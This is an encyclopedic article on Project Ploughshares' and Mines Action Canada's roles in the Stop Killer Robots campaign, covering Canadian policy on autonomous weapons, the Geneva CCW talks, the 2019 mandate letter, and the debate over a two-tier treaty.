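# Project Ploughshares in the Stop Killer Robots campaign and its Canadian coalition

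## The organisations and the start of the Canadian campaign, 2013 to 2016

Project Ploughshares, based in Waterloo, Ontario, is the peace research institute of the Canadian Council of Churches. It belongs to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that wants a treaty to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Ploughshares publishes research on these weapons, speaks about them in Canada and at the United Nations, and presses the Canadian government to support such a treaty.

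An autonomous weapon system, which campaigners call a "killer robot", selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention once someone activates it. Some loitering munitions, which wait in the air over an area until a target appears, can identify and strike it on their own. *The Machines Aren’t Waiting*, a Project Ploughshares article from late 2025, reports that such munitions have already appeared in battle. It also describes a less clear-cut case. When 117 Ukrainian drones attacked Russian airbases on 1 June 2025, people chose the targets, but a drone that had locked on could finish the attack even if jamming cut its link to the operator.

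The campaign calls for "meaningful human control", which means that someone must understand, direct and be able to stop a use of force, and answer for it. In a guest post that appears with Mines Action Canada's *2016* (2016), the research associate Michael Binnington set out the usual shorthand for the human role. A human "in the loop" makes the decision to use force. A human "on the loop" watches the weapon and can stop it, though perhaps without enough time to judge the information it provides. With the human "out of the loop", the weapon targets and fires without human control. The campaign set out to ban weapons of this last kind.

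### Two Canadian organisations

Project Ploughshares grew out of what its co-founder Ernie Regehr saw in Southern Africa in the early 1970s, when he worked there for the Mennonite Central Committee, a church relief and peace agency. Newly independent states were building modern armed forces at the expense of development. By Project Ploughshares' own account, Murray Thomson, who then ran the volunteer-sending organisation CUSO, gave Regehr seed money, and the two started a six-month project in 1976. The Canadian Council of Churches adopted it the next year. Besides its public work, Ploughshares advises the council and its member churches on peace and security.

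Project Ploughshares is a small organisation. The spring 2026 issue of its quarterly journal, *The Ploughshares Monitor*, lists six staff, including a director who has served part-time since January 2026, and two research assistants. Individuals, churches, congregations and religious orders fund its work, along with the Simons Foundation Canada in Vancouver. Ploughshares puts research first and bases its advocacy on it. Every year, for instance, it files access-to-information requests with the state corporation that brokers Canadian arms sales to the United States, then publishes which companies sold what. The researcher Branka Marijan does much of its work on autonomous weapons.

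Mines Action Canada, in Ottawa, began in 1994 as a coalition of Canadian NGOs. By 2013 it had more than 35 members, working in fields from mine clearance to labour and human rights. Stop Killer Robots (2018) describes it as the Canadian partner of the international campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions. Mines Action Canada helped found Stop Killer Robots and has led the Canadian side from the start.

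Its model is the Ottawa Treaty of 1997, which bans antipersonnel landmines. In 1996 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty that covers such arms, produced only a weak amended protocol on landmines. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate a ban outside the CCW, which they finished the following year. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, the first coordinator of Stop Killer Robots, recalled this history in *Report on Activities* (Wareham 2016) and added that Norway did the same for cluster munitions after the CCW failed to deal with them in 2006. Because Canada had once led a weapons ban outside the UN's consensus process, Canadian campaigners could ask it to lead again.

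The comparison has limits, because landmines had been maiming people for decades, whereas in April 2016 governments including those of the United States, Russia and Israel still said that lethal autonomous weapons did not exist. Paul Hannon, executive director of Mines Action Canada, argued that the lesson of landmines was to act before a crisis. A closer precedent for acting early was the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, which banned them before anyone had used them. Mines Action Canada wrote a memorandum on the protocol for diplomats in May 2014. Ploughshares has since said that a ban is also harder to achieve than it was for landmines because autonomy is now part of sensors, drones and command networks, and few states want to give up what they see as the future of warfare.

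### The international campaign and the forum in Geneva

Seven NGOs set up the campaign at a meeting in New York on 19 October 2012 and launched it in London on 23 April 2013. By then its steering committee consisted of nine organisations, including Human Rights Watch, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (a group of scientists, lawyers and ethicists) and Mines Action Canada. In May 2014, Mines Action Canada counted 51 member organisations in the campaign. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025* (2025), it now has 301, in 76 countries.

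The steering committee still has nine seats, and Mines Action Canada holds one but Ploughshares does not. For several years Mines Action Canada also managed the international coalition's finances and human resources, until an independent secretariat in Geneva replaced that arrangement in 2025. The same Ottawa office has therefore acted as both a national campaign group and the international coalition's administrative host, which helps explain why accounts so often conflate the two.

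Membership of Stop Killer Robots is free. Under the campaign's *Membership Procedures* (2021), a member must endorse the goal of a treaty that prohibits and regulates autonomous weapons, commit to work for it, and follow a code of conduct. Staff vet each application and the steering committee approves it. The committee can expel a member that obstructs the campaign or fundamentally changes its stance on the weapons. Only NGOs can become full members, but university groups can join as academic partners, and companies, politicians and individuals can endorse the campaign's call. In 2013 the goal was a comprehensive ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons, and Ploughshares joined on that basis. The campaign later adopted a two-tier approach, with bans for some systems and rules for others.

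The campaign has aimed most of its lobbying at the CCW, a 1980 convention to which states attach separate protocols on particular weapons. By 2016 the convention had 123 parties, including all five permanent members of the UN Security Council. This membership makes it attractive to the campaign, because a protocol agreed there would have the approval of the states most able to build autonomous weapons.

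The drawback is that decisions require consensus. A proposal passes only if no party objects, so one state can block a proposal that ninety support. The rule applies to the talks themselves as well as to the text of any treaty. States meet each year to decide whether the talks will continue, for how many days and on what subject, and a single government can hold up any of these decisions. Ploughshares has described the result as a veto for every delegation, which Russia has used eagerly while other states quietly relied on it to avoid objecting themselves.

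States held informal meetings of four or five days in May 2014, April 2015 and April 2016. Dozens of governments then wanted a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which would have more time and be expected to produce results. Stop Killer Robots' *Moving forward in 2016* (2016) records that only Russia explicitly refused, calling the step premature while states had no agreed definition of the weapons. Russia relented in December 2016, and the parties gave the new group ten days of meetings in 2017.

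Consensus also shapes the wording. Many states spoke of "meaningful human control", while the United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment". At the April 2016 meeting, states settled on "appropriate human involvement", which Wareham called awkward and which committed them to little. She thought the CCW could still produce a ban, but wanted states to start a process elsewhere if it failed, as they had for landmines.

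### The launch in Ottawa, April 2014

Mines Action Canada began the Canadian campaign on 9 July 2013 with an online petition, "Keep Killer Robots Fiction". The petition asked the government to outlaw fully autonomous weapons in Canada at once, so that nobody could develop or deploy them there, and to back a pre-emptive global ban. Hannon complained that Canada had been silent. That November, Canadian diplomats made brief statements at the CCW, calling the weapons an emerging issue to which the government was giving "due consideration" and supporting the proposal to start talks.

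The public launch took place on 28 and 29 April 2014, two weeks before those talks opened. Mines Action Canada first met other peace, disarmament and development groups to build a stronger Canadian presence on the issue. That evening it held a panel at Ottawa City Hall with four speakers: Hannon, Wareham, Peter Asaro of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, and Ian Kerr, who held a research chair in ethics, law and technology at the University of Ottawa. Kerr had written in a newspaper article the day before that the worry was people voluntarily giving up control to machines, not a robot uprising.

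The next morning Mines Action Canada gave a breakfast briefing, "Bagels and 'Bots", for parliamentarians, their staff and other NGOs. Some of the guests had never heard of the issue. The speakers then held a press conference on Parliament Hill, where they called on Canada to become the first country to declare a moratorium on developing and producing killer robots.

Ploughshares had no visible part in any of this. Stop Killer Robots' *Outreach in Ottawa, Canada* (2014) lists as participants the Nobel Women's Initiative, the Canadian branch of the Pugwash Conferences (a scientists' disarmament network), Amnesty International Canada, Mennonite Central Committee Canada, the Rideau Institute and the Canadian Red Cross. The list ends with unnamed other NGOs, so someone from Ploughshares may have attended. Mines Action Canada and its guests did the organising and speaking.

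The press was receptive, and a *Globe and Mail* editorial urged Canada to push for a global protocol "limiting their development and use", which fell short of a ban. Global News' *Stop killer war machines* reported that the Conservative government did not respond directly and that only Liberal and New Democratic members came to the breakfast. The defence department had assured campaigners that it had contracted no research on such weapons, and the campaigners had no evidence of Canadian companies building them. A Canadian moratorium would therefore have stopped no known work, and its value would have been as an example to others.

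### How Ploughshares came in

The example came instead from Clearpath Robotics, a firm with 56 employees in Kitchener, next to Waterloo, which announced a policy to "not manufacture weaponized robots that remove humans from the loop". Its co-founder and chief technical officer, Ryan Gariepy, drafted an accompanying open letter calling for an international ban. Clearpath had worked for the Canadian and US defence departments and said it would keep supplying military clients with robots for tasks such as logistics, reconnaissance, and search and rescue. Campaigners believed that no company had made such a pledge before. Vice doubted that it would change much while the large arms manufacturers stayed away, a fair objection if the aim was to halt production. But the pledge did raise the issue in the Waterloo region, where a peace institute was based.

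The open letter announcing the pledge is dated 13 August 2014, and Stop Killer Robots' *Company pledges it won't develop killer robots* (2014) reproduces it in full. Mines Action Canada welcomed it in a press release the same day. Gariepy also gave the year as 2014 in a later statement from Clearpath Robotics (2017). University of Waterloo's *A time to act* (2018), an article about Ploughshares' work, mistakenly dates the pledge to 2013.

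Ploughshares began working on autonomous weapons in 2015. The university's article attributes this to local initiatives, especially Clearpath's, and to seeing NGOs come together in the international campaign. It is less certain when Ploughshares joined that campaign. Its own article of late 2025 gives the year as 2015, while the university says early 2016. The university was writing much closer to the event and is more specific, but it got the Clearpath date wrong, and Ploughshares should know its own history. Both could be nearly right if Ploughshares applied in 2015 and the steering committee approved the application some weeks later, though this is a guess. On either date, Ploughshares joined after the Canadian launch and the first round of talks in Geneva, so others deserve the credit for the early Canadian work.

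### A loose coalition

Ploughshares joined the international body. The Canadian coalition has always been more a name than an organisation. The University of Ottawa (2014) wrote of a "Canadian chapter" and listed as its members the four people who spoke at City Hall, two of whom worked in the United States. Mines Action Canada's petition page, *Keep Killer Robots Fiction*, used the name "Canadian Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". In practice, both names referred to a campaign that Mines Action Canada ran and that other groups and individuals joined when they chose.

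The coalition listed three Canadian organisations as formal members of Stop Killer Robots in 2018. By late April 2019 there were five, according to *Campaign to stop killer robots* by Canadian Unitarians for Social Justice (CUSJ), one of the five, which had just joined. *Member organisations*, a more recent list from Stop Killer Robots, includes CUSJ, Canadian Voice of Women for Peace, Engineers Without Borders Canada and Manitobans Against Indiscriminate Weapons. With Mines Action Canada and Ploughshares, that makes at least six. Clearpath's membership is doubtful. The Waterloo technology hub Communitech called the company a member in a report on an event that Ploughshares held in 2018, but under the campaign's published rules a company can only endorse.

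The government that these groups hoped to persuade changed while Ploughshares was joining the campaign. Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2015) notes that Canada told the CCW in April 2015 that it had no plans ever to acquire fully autonomous weapons. It supported neither a ban nor any other new law, and pointed to the legal reviews that states must already conduct when they acquire a new weapon. Before that year's election, the Liberal Party promised to work with experts and civil society on "appropriate policies" for autonomous weapons. It won, and Stop Killer Robots' *2015* (2015) listed Canada among the countries where expectations of action were high. In late January 2016, Mines Action Canada was still waiting for a national policy. That spring, Canada was one of five states to send the CCW a paper setting out their views before the April meeting.

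## Pressing Ottawa to support a ban, 2017 to 2021

By 2017, two years after taking office, the Liberal government had published one sentence of policy on autonomous weapons. That sentence, in its defence policy *Strong, Secure, Engaged*, committed the Canadian Armed Forces to "maintaining appropriate human involvement" in the use of lethal force but did not explain what was appropriate. Canada told the UN General Assembly the same year that the weapons called for a "deeper understanding", according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a briefing for Canadian parliamentarians (Shapiro, 2019). Campaigners therefore had little to argue against and first had to get Ottawa to take a position.

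### The researchers' letter

The most prominent appeal came from scientists. On 2 November 2017, Ian Kerr, who had spoken at the campaign's launch in 2014, and four AI researchers wrote to Justin Trudeau in *Open Letter to the Prime Minister of Canada* (Kerr, Bengio and colleagues, 2017). The four were Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Geoffrey Hinton of Google and the Vector Institute, Rich Sutton of the University of Alberta and Doina Precup of McGill University. More than 200 members of the Canadian research community signed the letter. Futurism's *Australian and Canadian AI Experts Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban* gives the number as 216.

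They asked Trudeau to announce Canada's support for a ban at the CCW talks later that month, and to commit to working with other states on a new international agreement. The request covered lethal weapons that "remove meaningful human control" from judging targets and using force, which was narrower than the ban on "the weaponization of AI" mentioned in their subject line.

Canada would have become the 20th country, and the first NATO member, to call for a ban. The Conversation listed the first 19, which included Mexico, Egypt, Pakistan and the Holy See. None of them was among the twelve countries that Shapiro names as known developers of weapons with autonomous features.

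According to UNSW (2017), the Australian university, Kerr coordinated the letter, and Australian researchers released a similar one at the same time. The campaign groups were linked to the letter through Kerr but did not write it. Mines Action Canada welcomed it. Some governments had worried at the CCW that a prohibition would hold back AI research in general, but Erin Hunt, the group's programme coordinator, pointed out as she prepared to leave for Geneva that AI researchers were now asking for one themselves. Project Ploughshares' *Canadians among experts calling for UN action on killer robots* had publicised an earlier appeal by the founders of robotics and AI companies, and Ploughshares later cited the Canadian letter in its own demands on the government.

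In April 2018, Hannon (2018) told delegates in Geneva that the Canadian experts were still waiting for a reply from Ottawa. In a House of Commons paper of 30 May, which Shapiro quotes, the government called a ban "premature, given that the technology does not currently exist". Two days later, the New Democrat MP Kennedy Stewart asked when the prime minister would respond and whether the government was working on a national policy (openparliament.ca, 2018).

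### How Ploughshares worked

Ploughshares followed the Geneva talks and told Canadians what their government did there. Branka Marijan covered the session of 25 to 29 March 2019 in Project Ploughshares' *Where does the world stand on killer robots*. Canada was one of a few countries arguing that existing international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, was sufficient. Its delegation made no statement on the first day and several on the second. Marijan thought these contained little that was new, except for a worrying statement that Canada was researching autonomy in weapons "through academic, industrial and governmental channels" and did not want to prejudge the results. Five years earlier the defence department had assured campaigners that it had contracted no research on such weapons. Shapiro nonetheless judged that Canada did not appear to be developing any. Marijan was evidently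 in Geneva again that August, because her photograph of the meeting accompanies Project Ploughshares' *We need to restart talks on regulating autonomous weapons*.

The University of Waterloo article of October 2018 shows Marijan in New York during the meetings of the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. It also announces a free public event on 14 November at the Canadian Clay and Glass Gallery in Waterloo, with Clearpath's Ryan Gariepy as the speaker. Ploughshares wanted to reach people in the technology sector and the wider community. Marijan thought a change in policy needed local involvement, saying it "just won't come from the top down". Gariepy was a suitable speaker because Clearpath had already pledged not to build such weapons and could not easily be dismissed as hostile to robotics.

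The same article reports that Ploughshares wanted Canada to join 26 countries "who have banned" lethal autonomous weapons, but those countries had only called for a ban. The figure of 26 fits between the campaign's counts of 19 governments in November 2017 and 29 in October 2019, and Shapiro describes the 29 as having called for international law to ban the weapons. Calling for a treaty is a much smaller step for a government than outlawing a weapon at home, so the mistake made Canada look further behind than it was.

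Mines Action Canada also did its own advocacy. In early 2018 it sent Paul Hannon to address the Canadian International Council in Halifax and booked Hunt for a panel on the AI arms race. In OpenCanada's *Why 'killer robots' are neither feminist nor ethical* (2019), Hunt argued that Ottawa's inaction was inconsistent with two of its own policies. Its feminist foreign policy aimed to reduce inequalities that weapons trained on biased data might worsen, and its $125 million AI strategy aimed to make Canada a leader on the ethics of the technology. She also had a new Ipsos poll, which the international campaign had commissioned in December 2018. Sixty per cent of Canadian respondents opposed autonomous weapons, up from 55 per cent in January 2017, while 15 per cent supported their use and a quarter were unsure.

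Ploughshares' most accessible works were two short explainers. It published *10 Things You Should Know About Killer Robots* on 27 March 2019, during that month's Geneva session. *5 Misconceptions about Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Marijan and Jaramillo 2020) answered objections that governments had raised at the CCW.

### The case for a ban in advance

Ploughshares' most frequent argument concerned accountability. It asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon picked and killed a target. Would it be the coder, the commander who deployed the weapon, or the developer of its facial recognition software? Humanitarian law binds people, so nobody can hold a computer to account under it. Governments that opposed new law replied that a weapon without meaningful human control was already illegal. Marijan countered with the example of a field commander who merely activates a system without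 understanding it or being able to override it. It is unclear whether existing law would hold that commander responsible for what the system does next. The example exposes a real gap, but states could try to close it without a ban by adopting a rule that holds the commander liable.

The University of Waterloo's article lists a lower threshold for conflict among Ploughshares' chief concerns but does not explain it. Shapiro gives the usual reasoning that a government may be more willing to order a strike when it has no pilots to lose. But remotely piloted drones already remove that risk, and the proposed ban would not have covered them. Marijan and Jaramillo made a related argument that applies better to autonomous weapons. If a machine attacks by mistake, its owner will struggle to prove that nobody ordered the attack, and the other side may retaliate.

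Ploughshares also feared an arms race. Militaries like autonomous weapons because the weapons multiply a force's strength and fight at machine speed, which gives rivals a reason to keep up. Marijan and Jaramillo expected the weapons to spread beyond armies to armed groups, authoritarian governments, police forces and border agencies, partly because components such as facial recognition were already in civilian use. Ploughshares therefore wanted to prohibit development as well as use. China supported a ban on use only, which would have let every country build the weapons and keep them ready for use.

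Marijan's broadest worry was that "tech is outpacing law". By 2019 more than 130 military systems could track targets autonomously, according to Ploughshares, while the CCW was still debating procedure and definitions after five years of talks. Ploughshares argued that states find it much harder to give up a weapon once armies have used it and come to see it as normal. It used this argument to answer the charge that a ban was premature, adding that governments could already understand what a fully autonomous weapon was and could prohibit it without waiting for one to appear.

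How far the ban would have been pre-emptive depends on how fully autonomous weapons are defined. Shapiro describes the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that attacks enemy radars without human intervention. Israel Aerospace Industries had already sold it to China, Germany, India, South Korea and Turkey, among others. Yet experts and governments disagreed about whether any fully autonomous weapon existed. To those who said that nobody could define one, Project Ploughshares offered the International Committee of the Red Cross's working definition, a weapon that can "independently select and attack targets". The Harpy seems to meet it. If so, a ban using that definition would have required several countries to give up weapons they already had, which is much harder to ask. By late 2020 Marijan and Jaramillo had shifted their emphasis to unreliable systems that someone could assemble "today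 and in the near future".

The United States made a humanitarian argument for the weapons, telling the CCW in 2018 that automated targeting could strike military objectives more accurately and with less harm to civilians. Marijan and Jaramillo accepted that this was possible but thought armies could have that precision while keeping people in control. They added that a machine may accurately hit the wrong target because its training data are biased or because it fails to account for a local custom. Human control has also failed badly. Shapiro recounts how a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, after its commander overruled a computer that had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. Shapiro concluded that autonomous weapons might cause fewer unintended deaths on average but fail in ways that people find harder to predict and accept.

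### The mandate letter of December 2019

On 13 December 2019, after an election that left the Liberals with a minority government, Trudeau instructed the new foreign minister, François-Philippe Champagne, to advance international efforts towards a ban on "the development and use of fully autonomous weapons systems". Eighteen months earlier, Trudeau's government had called a ban premature. The instruction appeared in Champagne's mandate letter, which sets out a minister's tasks, in a list on democracy, human rights and international law. The Office of the Prime Minister published the letter.

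The wording of Trudeau's letter to Champagne came almost directly from the Liberal election platform, *A Real Plan for the Middle Class*, which promised to develop and support "international protocols to ban the development and use of fully autonomous weapons systems". Trudeau told Champagne that his priorities drew heavily on the platform. The letter softened the promise a little, since a minister can advance international efforts without developing any protocol.

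It is less clear how the pledge got into the platform. The campaign had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons since 2013, the researchers had asked Trudeau for one by name, and the party adopted similar language. This is circumstantial evidence that the campaign supplied the idea. Neither group mentioned evidence of direct influence when it responded to the letter, such as a meeting with the people who drafted the platform or a submission they used. Mines Action Canada told its supporters "You read that right" and called the instruction "big news" from a government that had been "waffling" for years, but it did not claim credit.

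Ploughshares was equally pleased. Cesar Jaramillo wrote in *In a welcome shift, Canada makes banning killer robots a foreign policy* (Project Ploughshares, 2020) that Champagne might make Canada's most consequential contribution to arms control since the landmine treaty. Ploughshares' first response, *Canada to support a ban on autonomous weapons*, was more practical. It described Canada as "more an observer than a participant" since 2014 and said that a real change would require the government to endorse meaningful human control, accept that existing law was insufficient, and look for another forum if the CCW stayed deadlocked. The government would also have to win over its defence department, which might not welcome limits on new technology.

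Marijan discussed policy in more detail in *How Canada can get up to speed on the ban*, published by Project Ploughshares in March 2020. She wanted the government to define "appropriate human involvement", with the help of legal specialists, and to say when it thought human control was unnecessary. An American naval test showed why the definition mattered. A network of AI systems chose the target, and the only person involved, a ship's commander, just had to give the order to fire. A government could call that human involvement, but supporters of a ban did not accept it as control. Canada had ethical standards for AI in government services but not for military AI, and Marijan asked for those as well. She also wanted states meeting in Geneva to quickly adopt a negotiating mandate, a formal instruction to draft a treaty.

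She already doubted the government's commitment. When Champagne set out his foreign policy priorities in Montreal on 21 February, he did not mention autonomous weapons or any other disarmament issue.

### Silence in Geneva

The CCW had scheduled talks for June and August 2020, but the pandemic disrupted the year's diplomacy. When delegations met in September, largely online, Canada did not speak, Marijan reported on 4 January 2021 in Project Ploughshares' *Canada’s efforts on responsible AI must include ban on autonomous weapons*. She did not accept the pandemic as an excuse, because Germany had held online conferences in April and November, and Canada had made no meaningful contribution to either. Ploughshares had an interest in showing that the government was falling short, but *Policy Brief on Canada’s Position on Autonomous Weapons*, a legal analysis, makes a similar criticism, describing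 Canada's approach as "studied ambiguity" despite its stated support for a ban.

Marijan also criticized Canada's choice of where to be active. Canada and France had pushed for the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental body for the responsible use of AI, despite initial American opposition, and Canada was then chairing its council. She argued that responsible AI and autonomous weapons raised the same question of which decisions people should never leave to a computer. If a military could blame an algorithm for a death, she thought, companies and public services could avoid responsibility in the same way. She concluded that there could be "no responsible AI" without a ban on fully autonomous weapons and regulation of the rest.

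Eleven days later Trudeau sent a supplementary mandate letter to Marc Garneau, who had replaced Champagne. The Office of the Prime Minister's *Minister of Foreign Affairs Supplementary Mandate Letter* (2021) does not mention autonomous weapons, but Trudeau wrote that nothing in it replaced earlier commitments, so the 2019 instruction still stood. The instruction lapsed after the next election. The letter that the Office of the Prime Minister (2021) published for Mélanie Joly on 16 December 2021 contains dozens of tasks, including an international anti-corruption court and a cultural diplomacy strategy, but nothing on autonomous weapons or disarmament, and no clause that carries the older commitments forward. The following month, Project Ploughshares wrote in *Restoring Canada's Arms Control and Disarmament Credentials* (2022) that Joly and the new defence minister, Anita Anand, had taken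 over "neglected portfolios in dire need of a revival".

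## The treaty they ask for and the case against it, 2022 to 2025

The campaign had stopped asking for a simple ban by December 2021, when the instruction to work for a ban disappeared from the foreign minister's mandate letter. In *Statement on Options for Future Work*, Wareham (2019) still urged states to prohibit weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. In November 2019, the campaign circulated a proposal for a treaty that would combine prohibitions with "positive obligations", duties states must carry out for the weapons that remain legal. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *FAQ Treaty Elements* (2020) explains the proposal.

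The change had to do with scope. A ban on "fully autonomous weapons" needs an agreed line between full autonomy and something less, and a state could avoid the ban by giving a person a token role. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2020) proposed covering every weapon that picks its target by processing sensor data, so that "problematic technology does not escape regulation". That scope also includes the automatic defences that ships already use against missiles, which few navies would give up. The campaign therefore needed rules for the weapons it was willing to leave legal.

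Many governments were moving in the same direction as the campaign. *Areas of Alignment* (2021), by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, examined what states had said at the CCW in September 2020. Those that favoured new law generally wanted both prohibitions and regulations, and they named many of the same elements of control as the campaign. The clinic and Human Rights Watch had argued for a treaty together since 2012, so the clinic had a stake in finding agreement.

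### The bans and the rules

The campaign defines an autonomous weapon by how it functions, so any system could count as one if someone sets it up so that sensor processing determines what it hits, when and where.

According to Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies*, the campaign wants to ban two kinds of system. The first is any system that does not allow meaningful human control, such as a weapon whose area or duration of operation nobody can limit, or one that can change its type of target mid-mission without human approval. The second is any system that uses sensors to target people, even if a human controls it.

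Every other autonomous weapon would stay legal under rules on its design and use. The campaign gave its reasons for most of these in Stop Killer Robots' *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024):

- The user must understand how the weapon works, and the weapon must be predictable and reliable. Otherwise the user cannot anticipate the effects of an attack or explain them afterwards, and it becomes unclear who is responsible.
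- The user must understand the place where the weapon will operate and how it will behave there. A system that works well in a desert may misread a town.
- The user must be able to limit the weapon in time and space. A commander who judges at noon that a road is clear of civilians knows little about the same road at six.
- The user must be able to limit the types of target, a requirement that the campaign added in Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). The purpose is to keep the weapon to what its user lawfully intended to attack.

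The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which also supports a two-tier treaty, would limit the situations and scale of use as well. Without a limit on scale, one activation could lead to more strikes than any person had considered. The campaign's submission does not list a duty to supervise the weapon and call it off, though it presents its list as incomplete. A time limit partly serves the same purpose, since the weapon has to stop whether or not anyone is watching.

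Project Ploughshares' *Submission on autonomous weapons systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* is about a page long and dated 27 May 2024. Like the campaign, Ploughshares asked for a binding two-tier treaty and a ban on antipersonnel systems, but its design differed from the campaign's. It wanted an explicit ban on autonomy in weapons of mass destruction, including nuclear weapons, for which the campaign's submission has no separate rule. It also wanted to sort the remaining systems by risk. Systems that affect the health and safety of civilians, including less lethal ones that can immobilise people, would count as high-risk and require "demonstrable human control in time and space". Moderate-risk systems would have to be transparent in how they function. Voluntary best practices could be enough for low-risk systems.

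The campaign wants binding duties for every system it would not ban, rather than Ploughshares' sliding scale. Ploughshares' version might be easier for armed forces to accept, but it leaves open who would assign a weapon to a category. It is also hard to see how voluntary practices would guarantee the "clear" human control that Ploughshares wanted even for low-risk systems. The two submissions also differ on the forum. The campaign ruled out the CCW and asked for a mandate from the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Ploughshares asked only for a forum open to all states parties and civil society.

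### Three weapons under the treaty

A system that automatically defends a ship against incoming missiles is within the treaty's scope, because nobody approves each shot, but neither of the campaign's bans applies to it. Its targets are objects, and the crew can confine it to the airspace around the ship and to the hours when they expect an attack. They would still have to know what else might trigger it, such as a civilian aircraft, and switch it off when that became likely. Under Ploughshares' scheme, the same system might be low-risk in mid-ocean and high-risk near a busy airport, which suggests that the categories would have to apply to each use of a weapon rather than to each model.

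The drones in Ukraine's June 2025 raid on Russian airbases are harder to classify. Marijan cited the raid to show that autonomy was already shaping the battlefield, but did not say how a treaty should treat such drones. That depends on what a drone could do after locking on. If it could strike only the bomber its operator had picked, a person chose the target, and the drone arguably falls outside the campaign's definition. If it could lose that bomber and find a similar one, sensor processing made the choice, and the rules for permitted systems would apply. If it could switch to a different type of target without approval, the campaign would ban it. An inspector could not tell these drones apart from the outside, because the difference is in the software.

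The last case is a system that fires on people who match a sensor profile. Human Rights Watch gives weight, heat and sound as examples. Both Ploughshares and the campaign would ban such a system, even if a commander fenced off the area, set a time limit and watched throughout. The campaign argues that fences and markings cannot fully protect civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Its deeper objection is that the machine reduces people to data points, and that bias in the data could affect who is killed.

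This ban depends on what a weapon's sensors look for, not on who it kills. The campaign would only regulate a weapon that recognises tanks, even though it also kills their crews. That distinction makes legal sense because a tank is usually a lawful target, whereas a person's heat signature does not show whether the person is fighting, fleeing or surrendering. It is harder to reconcile with the argument from dignity, since no one decides to kill each member of the tank's crew either.

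### Is existing law enough?

Leah West, a Carleton University professor and former Canadian Forces officer and federal national-security lawyer, considers the existing laws of war adequate. Reevely (2026), in *For Canada, the march of the killer robots*, reported her argument that whoever gives a machine the freedom to attack is responsible for what it does, just as an officer is responsible for ordering a strike on flimsy information, and that not knowing how the system works is no excuse. West also thinks faster and more precise fighting would kill fewer innocent people. She sees little risk in using these systems where everything in range is a military objective, but does not think current ones are ready for areas with civilians.

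The ICRC replies in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* that existing law restricts these weapons but "does not provide all the answers". Their users will probably not know who or what the weapons will strike, or when and where. This is a problem for West's position, because holding a commander liable settles whom to punish after an unlawful attack but does not give the commander the information needed to avoid one. West could answer that fear of liability will stop officers from using weapons they do not understand, though that depends on whether anyone enforces the law. Her own confidence in American commanders was shaken when US forces bombed an alleged drug-smuggling boat off Venezuela a second time and killed the survivors of the first attack. But she called the second attack a blatant violation of existing rules, so it shows a failure to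 obey the law rather than a gap in it, and a new treaty could be ignored too.

*Policy Brief on Canada's Position on Autonomous Weapons*, by the law professor Craig Martin, draws on a growing body of legal opinion that weapons with little or no human supervision cannot always comply with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, and concludes that Canada should support a binding treaty. A common objection is that using such a weapon is already illegal. A better argument for a treaty is that it could set a common minimum for human control, whereas each state now decides in its own weapons reviews how much is enough.

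Marijan's replies concern how the technology affects decisions. She told Reevely that AI companies have no superior military versions of their products, so armed forces would get the same systems that make confident mistakes in civilian use. This weakens West's hope of greater precision, at least for now. Marijan also fears that opposing AI systems could respond to each other in ways their commanders neither understand nor control. Liability would be little help, because the conflict could escalate before anyone worked out who was responsible.

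Daniel Araya, a senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Waterloo, considers automated warfare "inevitable". He argues that AI is too fast and too useful for armies to keep waiting for humans, and that neither China nor the United States is likely to hold back. He still thinks automated weapons might prove more dangerous than nuclear ones, and he wants international limits, with Canada as a mediator. Marijan agrees that only countries working together can restrain military AI. Neither explains how to bring in the states that are furthest ahead. The ICRC points to earlier bans on landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers, but armies did not see any of those weapons as the future of warfare.

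Alexander Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute objects to how both sides frame the choice. For *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), Blanchard and Goussac interviewed officials from every UN regional group and found them weighing many options besides a treaty. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Blanchard criticised a "ban or bust" mentality and argued that political declarations or legal guidance could still influence behaviour and prepare the way for binding rules. Recent experience with declarations is discouraging. The Biden administration led a declaration on military AI in 2023, which Canada signed and more than 60 countries have endorsed, but Marijan saw no sign in late 2025 that the Trump administration would support it.

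Verification remains the largest gap in the proposals. If a weapon can work with or without human approval depending on its settings, other states need a way to learn which settings an army used. Neither Ploughshares nor the campaign suggested one in its submission.

The Canadian government was closer to West than to Ploughshares. In its 2024 response to the Secretary-General, *Canada’s views on Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, it opposed fully autonomous weapons but found it "unclear at this stage what gaps" a new treaty would fill. It held that commanders are accountable for all force used under their command, whether by a person or a machine. But it opposed fully autonomous weapons partly because they would make responsibility "difficult to trace", which is close to the campaign's argument for new law.

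### Advocacy in Canada

Mines Action Canada did most of the visible campaigning in these years. On 19 September 2022, at Ottawa's SAW Gallery, it and Stop Killer Robots held the Canadian premiere of *Immoral Code*, the campaign's documentary about whether a machine should ever make life-and-death decisions. The panel Hunt announced included nobody from Ploughshares. Its members were Paul Hannon, Charlotte Akin of Stop Killer Robots and Jason Millar, who holds a research chair in the ethical engineering of robotics and AI.

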